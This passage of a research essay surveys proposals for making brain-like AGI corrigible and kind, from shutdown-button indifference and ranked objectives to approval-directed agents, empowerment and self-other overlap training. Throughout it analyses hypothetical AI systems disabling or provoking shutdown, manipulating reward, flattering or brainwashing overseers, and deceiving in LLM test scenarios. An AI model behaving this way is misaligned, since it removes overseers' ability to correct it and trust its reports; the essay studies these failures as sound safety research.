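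compensation = (best expected score on X) − (best expected score on Y)

Suppose the system gets 10 points for finishing the solar cell and 1 for a clean shutdown, and the engineer has a 50% chance of pressing the button. The system can disable the button or trick her into pressing it, but the effort for either takes half a point off its score. These numbers are invented. The compensation is 10 − 1 = 9, and the table gives the expected score for each choice.

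| | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Get it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown worth 1 | 5.5 | **9.5** | 0.5 |
| Shutdown worth 20 | 15 | 9.5 | **19.5** |
| Shutdown worth 1, with compensation of 9 | **10** | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The system disables the button in the first row and provokes the engineer in the second. It leaves the decision to her only when it is compensated, because it then gets 10 either way and would lose half a point by interfering.

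This proposal comes closer than one might expect to fitting the reward slot. A brain-like AGI already has a critic, so the programmers could have the reward rule read the critic's estimate at the moment of the press and pay the difference between carrying on and stopping. In the formula for temporal-difference learning, such a payment makes the error zero, so the learner acquires neither a taste for interruptions nor an aversion to them. The rule would have to detect the press and read two numbers. (It would also need rehearsals, since a system that has been off ever since its first press has learned nothing from it.)

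The scheme still gives the system no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the wire to the button comes loose, and the system would lose 0.1 points by fixing it. An indifferent system gets 10 points if it ignores the wire and 9.9 if it fixes it, so it ignores the wire. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, addressed this problem with a safety layer that gives agents an incentive to protect its key elements. He proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", though stronger forces in other universes could break it. Nayebi adds that indifference does not ensure that the system is honest or that its successors will accept shutdown.

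Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who helped write the 2015 paper, found a deeper flaw in this version. The compensation subtracts the shutdown goal's score, and a rule of thumb in the field is never to put a minus sign in front of a utility function. If the system can make a clean shutdown look as though it will go badly, at −5 points instead of 1, its compensation rises from 9 to 15. The shutdown then goes fine and the system gets 16 points in total, so it has an incentive to get the button pressed after all.

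### Deference first, the task last

Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, points out that a system trained to carry out its last instruction has a reason to resist a new one. If it has been told to fetch coffee, for example, a new instruction could stop it from doing so. He considers making it value the next instruction instead, but then it has a reason to refuse shutdown, because after shutdown there will be no next instruction. He proposes that the system's first priority be to shut down if told to, its second to stay open to new instructions, and its third to do what it was last told, though he admits that this feels like a clumsy hack.

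Nayebi provides the mathematics for a ranking of this kind. His agent has five objectives, in order of importance:

1. Wait for the human's approval before acting (+1 for waiting, −1 for acting without it or for shutting down unasked).
2. Keep the off switch as usable as it was.
3. Say only true things (+1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1).
4. Avoid side effects that close off future options.
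5. Do the task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of a higher priority. For task scores of up to 10 points, weights of 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1 satisfy his inequalities if the smallest side effect that counts scores −0.5. The table reuses the example of the engineer and the solar cell, again with invented scores.

| What the system does | Wait (×100) | Switch (×70) | Truth (×60) | Side effects (×50) | Task (×1) | Total |
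|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, and she shuts it down | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | **161** |
| Waits, but lies so that she lets it finish | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Shuts itself down unasked | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −39 |
| Disables the switch and finishes | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 10 | −125 |

Waiting honestly wins by a wide margin, even though the system loses the solar cell. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, every optimal agent with suitable weights waits honestly. He also proves that if the agent learns the objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly, its chance of failing is at most proportional to the size of the errors. People also end up no worse off on average if the human reliably shuts the system down whenever that looks better than letting it proceed, and if being off is not harmful in itself.

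These theorems are about how to combine five scores that someone has already defined. The agent waits because waiting scores more than everything else put together. It then obeys because, under the rules of the game, it is off once it has waited and the human has said "off". Nayebi assumes a simulator that gives the next state of the world for every state and action. He also assumes that each sentence the agent can utter comes with a list of the situations in which it is true.

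The definition of a working switch shows how much can go missing at this stage. Nayebi counts a switch as working if waiting and hearing "off" takes the system to a state in the shutdown region. But he defines that region to include every state that waiting and hearing "off" leads to. Taken literally, every switch passes, including one with a cut wire. (The table uses the meaning he evidently intended.)

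His extension to many rounds has a more serious limit. The proof requires the margin protecting each safety objective to exceed everything the agent could gain in later rounds. Those conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one. Larger weights don't help, because they also raise the possible future gains. A system that designs solar cells has to plan much further ahead than this limit on γ allows.

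With γ at 0.99, the example's result reverses. If the system lets the engineer shut it down, it gets 161 points and then 1 point a round for being safely off, or about 260 in all. If it disables the switch, it loses 125 points once, but can then earn up to 170 points every later round by asking permission from someone who can no longer stop it, for a total of up to about 16,700. Nayebi's game rules this out by making "off" always take effect when the system has waited for it. But real switches break, and a system can collect a reward for deferring only while it is running, so the reward gives it another incentive to stay on.

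The weighted sum is still a single number. If it reaches the system through a reward channel that the system can rewire, Nayebi's own result about tampering applies to it.

### Reward for the overseer's power

Harms tried to write down a single quantity that a purely corrigible system should increase, rather than build deference from separate parts. He settled on the overseer's power, which is roughly how much better things go by her own standards when her actions express her values than when they express a random set of values.

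His example is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and who usually orders her favourite. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, her power over dinner is about 31 points. If they always bring it, her power is about 57. If they ignore her orders and work out her favourite from her body language, she always gets pizza and her power is zero, because nothing she does makes any difference.

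A system with only Sympathy Reward would not object to the third set of servants as long as the queen enjoyed her dinner, so the example isolates something that the prosocial drive lacks. But a reward rule to supply it would have to identify the overseer, tell what she is doing on purpose, and work out what would have happened if she had wanted something else. No sensor can measure the last of these, so it would have to come from the system's own world-model, as would the extra penalty Harms needed to stop the system from changing her values.

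In 2025 Harms disavowed the formula. It measures power as a difference, subtracting how well things go in a comparison case, and he realized that an agent could raise its score by making that case terrible. The comparison case includes the ordinary situation in which people ask for what they actually want, so a system maximizing this quantity would wreck the world whenever its overseer's orders matched her values. The problem again came from a minus sign, and according to Harms, none of the other researchers who read his work seemed to notice it.

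Harms still thinks corrigibility is the right target. The failure of one formula doesn't refute that, but it is evidence against the claim that corrigibility is simple enough for an engineer to specify. People may understand "let her correct you" at once and still be unable to define it formally. Experiments can't yet make up for the lack of a formal definition. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed from the proposal, and nobody had built a benchmark or done a training run.

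### Known states and unlabelled concepts

Apart from the reward button, these proposals mostly define a utility over situations that the theorist can already describe. In Nayebi's game, the formula can refer to whether the system waited and whether its sentence was true. The grounding problem makes this difficult in a brain-like AGI, because programmers can compute "the overseer's power" only after finding the overseer among the system's unlabelled concepts.

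Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, discusses a system that tries to move people toward the conclusions they would reach by themselves, given unlimited time to reflect. He thinks this is worth considering, but he has "no idea" what reward function or training environment could directly give a brain-like AGI such an abstract motive. The same problem applies to a desire to preserve the overseer's power or to keep an off switch usable.

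The theorems describe an agent that maximizes a utility. Even if the programmers can compute the score and use it as a reward, training may not produce an agent that maximizes that score. A system that gets +1 for waiting might come to value the engineer's permission, but it might equally come to value the ritual of asking or the reward itself.

Herd answers that the pointer can be rough. He wrote in 2024 that LLMs already understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. A brain-like AGI that had learned human language would presumably also have some concept of following an instruction, and the engineers would have to find that concept but not define it. For this step he borrows Byrnes's plan of planting a desire directly. If the system then wants, even roughly, to do what people tell it, they can tell it to be honest, check before doing anything drastic, and explain how it would interpret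 various commands. If they dislike the answers, they can shut it down and re-engineer it.

One reader of Byrnes's 2026 post made a similar case. The reader agreed that deference has no precise definition and that the problem can't be solved in the limit, but thought it might be fairly easy to solve well enough, with humans making the judgment calls.

This is a good reply to the demand for a perfect formula, because engineers can test a rough desire to stop on command by telling the system to stop, long before it is dangerous. It is less help in specifying a reward function, since it bypasses that problem, and Byrnes doubts that planted desires survive continued learning. In 2025, Herd wrote that he expected instruction-following to be harder than he had first thought, though probably still easier than full alignment with human values.

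## The case for building deference out of the wish for approval

People often defer to those they admire, and Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is a large part of the reason. If programmers could build that reward into an AI and make it admire its overseer, the mechanism that produces kindness might also produce deference, and engineers might not need to invent a separate drive for it. The idea combines Byrnes's theory with work that Paul Christiano did in the 2010s.

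### Approval in place of a goal

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent with a human overseer, Hugh. Before each action, the agent estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, and takes the option with the highest expected rating. If the agent is working on a solar cell, it does so only because Hugh would approve of each step, and it stops if he would now rate stopping above continuing.

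Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because the agent predicts his ratings, but its choices depend on how he would rate each action. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. Christiano suggests penalizing a wrong crossing heavily and excess caution only slightly. If Hugh gave an unnecessary detour 0.995, for instance, the agent would take the detour.

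Building deference out of the wish for approval should make mistakes less damaging. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, whereas an approval-directed agent whose overseer rates carelessly would simply work carelessly. *Act based agents*, also by Christiano, adds that even a very rough model of people is enough to predict that they would disapprove of an agent killing them. He pictures a wide "crater" of good-enough interpretations of their wishes around the right one, all of which lead the agent to ask questions and avoid manipulation. The drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as its user.

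Christiano was unsure whether examples alone could define approval for a machine, or whether the machine would first need to share a vocabulary with its programmers. For a brain-like AGI, this question is another instance of the grounding problem.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

An agent is wireheading when it seizes control of the source of its reward instead of doing the work the reward was supposed to encourage. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski distinguishes an easy version of the problem from a hard one.

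The easy problem is that an agent that predicts its future score and tries to raise it has a reason to tamper with its own scoring system. The remedy is to have the agent judge each plan by its current utility function. If that function values solar cells, a plan to rewrite the function scores badly because rewriting it produces no solar cells. Demski calls such agents observation-utility agents.

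In the hard problem, the score depends on a human's judgment, so the agent can raise the score by deceiving or manipulating the human. Approval-directed agents use a similar remedy, judging each plan by what the human would think of it now. The ratings below are invented.

| Plan | Hugh's rating after the plan has worked | Hugh's rating of the plan today |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work honestly | 0.7 | **0.7** |
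| Do it badly and hide the faults | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Brainwash Hugh | **1.0** | 0 |

An agent that maximizes Hugh's later rating will brainwash him. An agent that maximizes today's rating will do honest work.

This leaves two difficulties. First, Hugh can't personally inspect every plan. Even one human considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and an AGI's plans would consist of concepts he could not read. The agent therefore needs a learned model of Hugh, which may be wrong. Second, the model is limited to what Hugh knows. If the system is inventing nanotechnology, it will consider steps Hugh doesn't understand, and the model will have no basis for rating them.

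Christiano's answers relied on iterated distillation and amplification, a family of training methods that Byrnes has never expected to work very well. Byrnes still thought the idea of an approval-directed agent might be worth saving.

### Alex and Hugh

Byrnes (2026) tries to make the case for building deference out of the wish for approval in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. In 2022 he argued that human desires work roughly like those of an observation-utility agent, since many people would refuse to wirehead if offered the chance. He now proposes that human pride is a working example of approval-directed motivation.

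Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who takes pride in being honest. He claims that behind such pride there is always at least one person, here called Hugh, whom Alex greatly admires and who thinks honesty is good. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. A thought alone can trigger Approval Reward or its opposite, so the plan already feels bad, and Alex drops it even if he is very confident that it would succeed.

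The imagined Hugh does the job of the learned model. He is available whenever Alex thinks about what to do, and no human has to be hired for the role. He may not need to understand Alex's work either. When one reader raised the problem of overseers who know less than the system, Byrnes replied that a string theorist might take pride in acting in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could evaluate string theory. Such an imagined judge assesses the physicist's conduct rather than the physics. That probably works for lying, which Hugh would recognize in any field. It works less well for a danger hidden in the technical details, because Hugh would have to understand the plan to object to it.

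In the AGI case, the system would take Alex's place and its supervisor would take Hugh's, and honesty would be replaced by a wider set of traits that includes loyalty, obedience and integrity. Suppose the supervising engineer tells the system to stop work on the solar cell, but it could change her mind by showing her misleading figures. A system that wanted her to press a reward button might show them to her. But if it admired her and knew she would despise the trick, it would have a reason to reject the plan as soon as it thought of it.

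Byrnes allows that Alex may still deceive Hugh if other considerations outweigh this motive. The motive also depends on what Alex believes about Hugh, who might not care about honesty.

Sznycer's evolutionary account of pride independently supports tying it to other people's opinions. But convincingly faking honesty can raise those opinions as much as being honest, so an engineer can't tell from the account whether pride will produce honesty or a good imitation of it.

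Byrnes says the human case takes approval-directed agents from sounding "maybe plausible" to being clearly compatible with powerful general intelligence. He says he doesn't know whether this leads all the way to a safe AGI.

### An imagined judge that nobody corrects

A reader of the post objected that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback will correct it. The reader also doubted that people who work on philosophy or long-term strategy care mainly about imaginary judges, and thought they wanted the approval of real colleagues.

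Byrnes replied that he studies what a few people sometimes do to learn what a brain can do, and that he was not offering a plan. The Wright brothers similarly learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like a bird. Some people, he pointed out, act on their self-image even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. That is evidence that an imagined judge can be stable, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a stable judge can still be wrong.

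*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the same difficulty in a different way. If the real Hugh's reactions continually retrain the system's sense of what he would approve of, then sooner or later the world will change, for instance through new technology, and his reactions will no longer match what the designers intended. If the retraining stops, the system's other concepts will keep changing as it learns, and its old sense of "honest" will gradually lose its meaning. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable but leans toward continued retraining, because that is how things already work among humans.

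Letting the overseer keep changing the system's picture of her is probably the right choice for deference as well, since she would otherwise lose some of her control. But her actual reactions then keep training the system, and a manipulative system would learn to influence those reactions.

Byrnes also worries that the wish for approval may restrain only those who could get caught. He presents this as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that it couldn't imagine getting caught in, and then nothing would hold it back. The optimist replies that Byrnes fears getting caught even by people who wouldn't particularly mind the lie, yet hardly minds annoying people in public when he is confident that he is right, so he must be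 protecting his pride in being honest and correct. Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

### Person-first and desire-first

He describes two ways someone can come to take pride in a trait, and regards them as ends of a spectrum. His example is Bob, a proud wine connoisseur.

On the person-first route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities think wine is wonderful. They are pleased when he talks about it, their pleasure rewards him, and he soon feels proud of his wine knowledge even when he is alone.

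On the desire-first route, Bob starts out loving wine. When he meets another enthusiast, his excitement about wine makes him admire that person. His new idols would approve of a connoisseur, so Approval Reward makes him proud to be one. Byrnes suspects that a second mechanism contributes, in which Bob's enthusiasm affects his sense of what other people feel. Byrnes once attributed this to a false belief that others share one's tastes, which a smart AGI would soon correct. He now leans toward a kind of cross-talk between thoughts that needs no false belief and might therefore last, though he is still quite uncertain about the details.

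Deference seems to call for the person-first route. The programmers choose Hugh, the system comes to admire him, and it adopts the traits he values. Byrnes objects that the programmers can choose whose approval matters but have little control over how the system gets it. Hugh will approve of many different things the system does, and he will express approval each time, even when what it did had nothing to do with honesty.

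Suppose the system makes 100 reports to Hugh. In 80 it is honest and seems honest, and he approves. In 10 it is honest but seems evasive, and he disapproves. In the last 10 it lies convincingly, and he approves. A learner that expects approval to follow honesty predicts his reaction correctly 80 times, while one that expects approval to follow the appearance of honesty is right all 100 times. Byrnes thinks "coming across as honest" is the easier lesson because how the system comes across predicts how the other person will react a moment later.

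Demski describes a similar problem for a system that learns from labelled examples of bridge-building. The hypothesis that a bridge is whatever the humans labelled as one always fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does.

The designers might hope the system first learns to win approval by good means, so that they can freeze its motives before it discovers sneaky means. Byrnes doubts that the good means will come first. He expects the person-first route to produce something closer to an ordinary status-seeker, willing to lie and cheat for praise.

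Byrnes has more hope for the desire-first route, at least for honesty. The programmers would make confusion unpleasant for the system and understanding delightful. The desire to understand isn't much use for safety by itself, since any goal-seeking agent has reasons to avoid confusion. But combined with Approval Reward, it might grow into pride in finding out the truth and telling people. Byrnes thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty himself. He admits that part of the appeal may be familiarity, and that nobody who knew algorithms but not humans would propose such a roundabout design.

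Byrnes names no innate desire that could grow into pride in obeying. In his other example of the desire-first route, people learn that compassionate friends are good to have, and come to be proud of being compassionate themselves. Perhaps a system that relied on obedient helpers could come to admire obedience in the same way, but that is doubly speculative. Without such a starting point, the programmers have only the route that Byrnes expects to go wrong.

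### Flattery or brainwashing

By July 2026, less than four months after Byrnes posted the Alex and Hugh example, he had turned against corrigibility as a target. He means Christiano's broad kind, an assistant that helps people with whatever they would be doing anyway. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers what could motivate such an assistant:

- If it wants people's immediate approval, it will flatter them.
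- If it wants their eventual approval, it will brainwash them, because brainwashed people approve of everything.
- If it wants to see itself as helpful, in the way most people understand the word, it will still flatter them. Most people don't find it kind or helpful when somebody refuses to "agree to disagree" and keeps pressing the point.

An assistant could instead take pride in pressing the point. Byrnes says this would turn it into his "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". That system would have read-only access to books and websites, try to work out what humanity should do about superintelligence, and report its findings whether or not people liked them. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but he still calls it his favourite and judges corrigibility "strictly worse and harder".

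His optimist suggests that a flatterer could still be useful for work that people can check. The pessimist answers that no checkable task would protect the world from a rogue superintelligence. The optimist also brings up debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a judge, but an assistant that wants the judge to feel good has little interest in winning. Finally, the optimist suggests that corrigibility might be safer, because a truth-seeking AGI could probably convince its listeners of anything if its designers made a mistake. The pessimist replies that a failed attempt at corrigibility would be fatal too.

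Finally, the optimist argues that corrigibility is a "basin of attraction", so a roughly corrigible system would help correct itself. This is close to Christiano's crater. The pessimist says the idea was always wishful thinking and doesn't see how it applies to brain-like AGI. Byrnes could have used his own argument here. A system that wants to look honest to Hugh is close to one that wants to be honest, but it has no reason to move closer, and it will hide the difference from him.

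Byrnes's verdict of "worse" rests partly on a strategic concern that doesn't affect how hard the assistant is to build. He believes hardly anyone is working to protect the world from rogue superintelligence, so an assistant that helps people with their existing projects wouldn't help much with that. For ordinary tasks, the optimist also has the stronger argument about checking, since an engineer can measure a solar cell's output even if the system tries to charm them.

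The claim that deference is harder to specify has better support, but mainly for an assistant that must give candid advice. A system that flatters the engineer will still stop when she tells it to, because stopping pleases her, but it may also hide anything that might make her want to stop it. The truth-seeking design is delicate too, because Byrnes says such a system will escape and take charge if it cares too much about the future, and won't concentrate on what matters if it cares too little. But he has at least a vague idea of which innate desire to start from, which he lacks for deference.

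### What an approval-based design still needs

If engineers built deference out of the wish for approval, they would not have to invent a new circuit or write a formula for the overseer's power or for what she would have said if the system had left her alone. They would still need the whole approval mechanism, including the friend-or-enemy setting that nobody has found in a brain. If Byrnes is right, deference built this way is harder to specify than a prosocial drive, because the engineers need everything the prosocial drive needs and must also control whose approval counts and what earns it.

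Choosing whose approval counts may be harder than it sounds. A video classifier could ensure that only Hugh's live reactions bring reward, but a learned concept of Hugh judges Alex's plans, and the classifier can't check that concept. Another reader of the March post asked what would happen if many copies of an AI came to seek the approval of their own collective instead of humanity's. People often do the same with their own groups, and a copy would probably understand the system's work far better than Hugh does.

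Admiration also attaches to a particular person, so it may not transfer when someone else becomes the overseer. If Hugh retires and a colleague takes over, the programmers can switch the classifier to her face in an afternoon, but the system may go on imagining what Hugh would have thought.

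## The case that little social circuitry is needed

Some researchers think both drives require less circuitry than the preceding proposals suggest. An agent that has to model people anyway might come to value them with only a small addition to its reward function, or with no addition.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that most human values come from a few simple drives. The main one is empowerment, the ability to bring about many different futures. He sees the desires for knowledge, status and even fun as ways of getting more of it. His main exceptions are sex and the altruism people feel toward family and allies.

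In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes guesses that about 30 innate reactions underlie human social behaviour and that Cannell would say about five. They disagree about status, for example. Cannell thinks infants learn to influence their parents' moods through the same general learning signal that teaches them to control their limbs. Byrnes replies that an infant can't work out what will empower it, so evolution must have supplied cruder drives that tend to empower it, such as a fear of heights.

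An engineer doesn't need to settle this, because a programmer could reward empowerment whether or not evolution did.

### Measuring empowerment

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment in 2005 as the most information an agent's actions can carry about what it later observes. Later researchers often replaced the observations with states of the world. Cannell prefers that version, because an agent that wanted control over its own observations could get a lot of it from a mirror. In symbols:

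empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S)

A is the agent's next few actions and S is the state they lead to. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, the number of bits the actions provide about the state. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(A) for choosing the actions. If each sequence of actions can lead to only one state, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

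Suppose an agent in a 5-by-5 room can move one square in any of four directions or stay put, and it looks two moves ahead.

| Where the agent is | Squares it can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the room | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner of the room | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Closed end of a narrow corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Locked in one square | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent with this reward would move from the corner to the centre and, if locked in, would value a key. Cannell reports that agents driven by versions of empowerment behave this way, although mostly in simple worlds.

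### Empowering someone else

Cannell would make the agent altruistic by rewarding it for other people's empowerment. He expects any AGI to have models of itself and of other people within its world-model. When a selfish agent considers a plan, it identifies itself in the predicted future and estimates how empowered it will be. An altruistic agent would run the same estimate on the other people in that future. Its models of them would start as copies of its model of itself, because most of what a mind knows about minds comes from its own case. They would diverge as it learned about each person.

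Cannell describes an early test by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues. An assistant in a gridworld tried to keep a leader's options open without knowing what the leader wanted. It opened a door for the leader and, when it planned far enough ahead, moved aside to let the leader reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, apparently to keep the leader out of a place with few options. In a game of tag, assistants with this kind of objective protected their leader better than assistants trained by direct supervision.

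Programmers can tell a gridworld assistant which piece is the leader, but the reward rule in a brain-like AGI would have to find people among unlabelled concepts. Cannell accepts that this grounding problem is fundamental. His tentative solution resembles Byrnes's, using crude innate detectors whose activity helps locate the learned concept. In his replies to Byrnes, he estimates that the instincts supporting altruism make up about half of the brain's innate machinery for grounding concepts, and sexual attraction the other half. He expects reverse-engineering and testing that machinery to be much of the work. So although his formula is short, connecting it to people may require much of the social circuitry it seemed to make unnecessary.

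Byrnes also points out that if other people's helplessness feels bad to the agent, the agent can stop thinking about them instead of helping. Sympathy Reward has the same weakness.

### Options that nobody may spend

Byrnes's main objection to the goal itself is that people want power so they can use it. Someone who spends her savings on a year with her friends has fewer options afterwards. A system that always aims to give her more options later would prefer that she never spend her savings, or even want to.

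Cannell replies that the designers could set a date. If a system maximizes human empowerment in 2048, its objective doesn't depend on what people do with that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this removes the specific problem, but he still worries about what the system would do to people before the deadline. For example, if contracts enforced by software coordinated people better than trust does, the system might remove their capacity for friendship. Cannell would prevent this with a learned model of people's short-term values and a conservative definition of the humanity to be empowered. Those additions are reasonable, but they bring back the detailed human values that empowerment was supposed to replace.

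A selfish agent can usefully gather options for itself because it already has goals to use them for. People's aims are less settled, and a powerful helper can change them. Byrnes compares a system that spends Monday earning money for someone with one that spends Monday making her hungrier for power, and doesn't see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell answers that a superhuman system could make her rich more efficiently by doing the work itself. That may be true, but her protection would then depend on which method is more efficient. The formula measures what she could do and, unlike Harms's measure of an overseer's power, leaves out what she wants.

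Empowerment is also a poor substitute for deference. Suppose an overseer can bring about a million outcomes with the system's help, and a working off switch adds one more. The switch raises her empowerment by only about 0.0000014 bits. If she used it, she would lose the system's help and most of the million outcomes, so a system maximizing her empowerment has a reason to stop her. Cannell considers corrigibility useful only if the agent starts with the wrong utility function, but designers can't assume that their agent will start with the right one.

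Cannell expects altruistic and selfish systems to behave alike at first, since both need knowledge and resources, so developers might not quickly find out which kind they have built. He would look for the difference by testing systems in simulated worlds and inspecting their internals.

### Empathy by default

Cannell's altruist still needs a rule that picks out other people. Beren Millidge thinks some concern for others can arise without one.

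Millidge (2023) notes in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that an agent experiences reward in only a few of the situations it can imagine, so it must estimate reward in the rest by treating similar internal states alike. A world-model that stored "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" as unrelated facts would need at least twice the space and twice the data, so an efficient one uses much of the same representation for both. The agent's estimate of how bad its own pain is then carries over to hers.

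Millidge expects this in essentially all mammals, and cites an experiment in which rats would not pull a lever for food if it gave another rat a painful shock. The rats evidently mind the other rat's shock, but the experiment can't show whether this requires a special mechanism.

Byrnes objects that learning corrects the mistake, as it does with tofu and feta. In the comments on Millidge's post, he uses the example of chocolate. Suppose the sight of a friend eating chocolate initially makes the agent expect 0.5 units of reward, and each disappointment removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 20 disappointments, the expectation has fallen to 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.06.

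Millidge replied that people often do lose empathy with repeated exposure. When they keep it, he suggested, another brain region may detect whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then deliver a real reward or punishment. Byrnes asked how the region would do this. Millidge comes close to conceding the point here, because his suggestion adds something like Byrnes's friend-or-enemy parameter.

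The check matters because modelling someone's feelings with one's own machinery doesn't determine whether one wishes them well. Byrnes imagines that Alice has stolen his kettle and burns her fingers on it. He would be pleased because it hurt her, even if she were alone and he never saw her again. He would be modelling her pain accurately and enjoying it.

Evolutionary trade-offs might have left the confusion between self and other partly uncorrected. Mafessoni and Lachmann (2019) modelled animals that interpret others using the circuits behind their own behaviour. This helps them in complex environments, but an animal that fails to inhibit those circuits will copy the action it sees instead of responding to it. They found that evolutionary trade-offs could hinder this inhibition and leave emotional contagion (catching others' feelings) as a by-product. An artificial learner might not face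 the same trade-offs.

Byrnes also narrowed his claim in April 2026, adding that some learned reactions, such as phobias, can resist correction for a lifetime. Expecting to be disgusted can cause real disgust, which then seems to confirm the expectation. He thinks the main reward system is different because expecting pleasure is not the same as feeling it. His own theory of sympathy relies on the kinds of reaction that can resist correction, so the disagreement is partly about which part of the brain sustains the confusion.

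Even if the spillover lasted, an AGI could only extend to people the feelings it had itself. One of Millidge's readers doubted that an AI without human physiology would share enough with us. Another thought that a fondness for chocolate was more likely to generalize to "it's good for me to eat chocolate" than to "it's good for me when Beren eats chocolate". The first would produce competition if chocolate were scarce. Millidge agreed that the effect depends on how the AGI represents itself. He hopes the effect would give engineers a starting signal to strengthen, but doesn't present it as a complete solution.

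### Training a network to blur self and other

The learner can correct its mistake only if it internally represents itself and the other person differently. An engineer could try to remove that difference. *Self-Other Overlap* (2024), a post from the company AE Studio, introduced a way to train a model so that its internal activity is more similar when it reasons about itself and about others, while trying to preserve its performance.

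Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested the method on three language models. In the main scenario, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one, which Bob and the model both want to steal. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the researchers counted the answer as deceptive if the model sent him to the room with the cheap one.

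They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model or Bob was planning the theft and receiving the suggestion. They ran each pair through the model, measured the mean squared difference between the activations at one layer, and trained the model to reduce that difference. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested each resulting model on 250 new versions of the scenario. They also tested two less similar scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which the models had deceived Bob at least 98.8% of the time before this training. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

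| Scenario | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, with a request to be honest | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

The effect is large, and in the two bigger models it carried over to scenarios that the training prompts did not cover. On a general ability test, the smallest model's score barely changed, while the others' scores fell from nearly 9 by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

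But being honest with Bob is not the same as caring about him. A thief advising himself would name the room with the expensive object. If training makes the model advise Bob as it would advise itself, it will name that room to Bob too. This answer is honest because Bob wants the same object as the model. If he wanted the cheap one, the same habit might send him to the wrong room.

A common version of this worry is that an AI asked to make someone a sandwich might make itself one instead. Byrnes thinks the problem is serious enough to make the proposal fail. Carauleanu and colleagues have a partial answer. They told each model that it and Bob had seen the same object in different places, then asked where Bob thought the object was. After training, the two smaller models were always right and the largest was right 95.2% of the time. So the models could still keep track of Bob's beliefs, though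 the test did not require them to act on wishes that differed from their own.

A second experiment, unlike the first, involved a learner pursuing reward. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, while a red agent didn't and tended to follow blue. Blue first earned reward for luring red to the fake landmark. It then trained for 10,000 more episodes with the same reward, plus a penalty for differences between its "self" and "other" activations. Afterward, blue behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

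This is some evidence that engineers can maintain overlap while the reward pushes against it. However, the "self" activations came from moments when red was out of sight, and the "other" activations came from the same scene with red added. The penalty therefore taught blue to process a scene in much the same way whether or not red was there. An agent that ignores red has no reason to set a trap for it or to help it. The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The experiment leaves open whether the overlap would survive further learning without the penalty, which matters because a brain-like AGI never stops learning.

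Carauleanu and colleagues also cite brain studies in which extraordinary altruists show more overlap than other people between their responses to their own distress and to someone else's, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap when they see pain. We would expect much the same pattern from Byrnes's circuit, since it also uses one's own feelings to read other people's. The method's advantage is that it might protect the overlap without anyone knowing how the brain does so. It would then replace one part of Byrnes's circuit, but something else would still have to make the other person's happiness rewarding, rather than their distress.

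### Kindness absorbed from culture

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, gives upbringing a much larger role. In *Empathy is not in our genes*, she argues that people acquire emotional contagion through social interaction. A baby who hears its own crying while upset can learn to connect the sound with the feeling, and another baby's crying may then upset it too. Parents who mirror a baby's expressions teach it similar connections. On her account, new experiences can strengthen or redirect empathy, and social change can break it.

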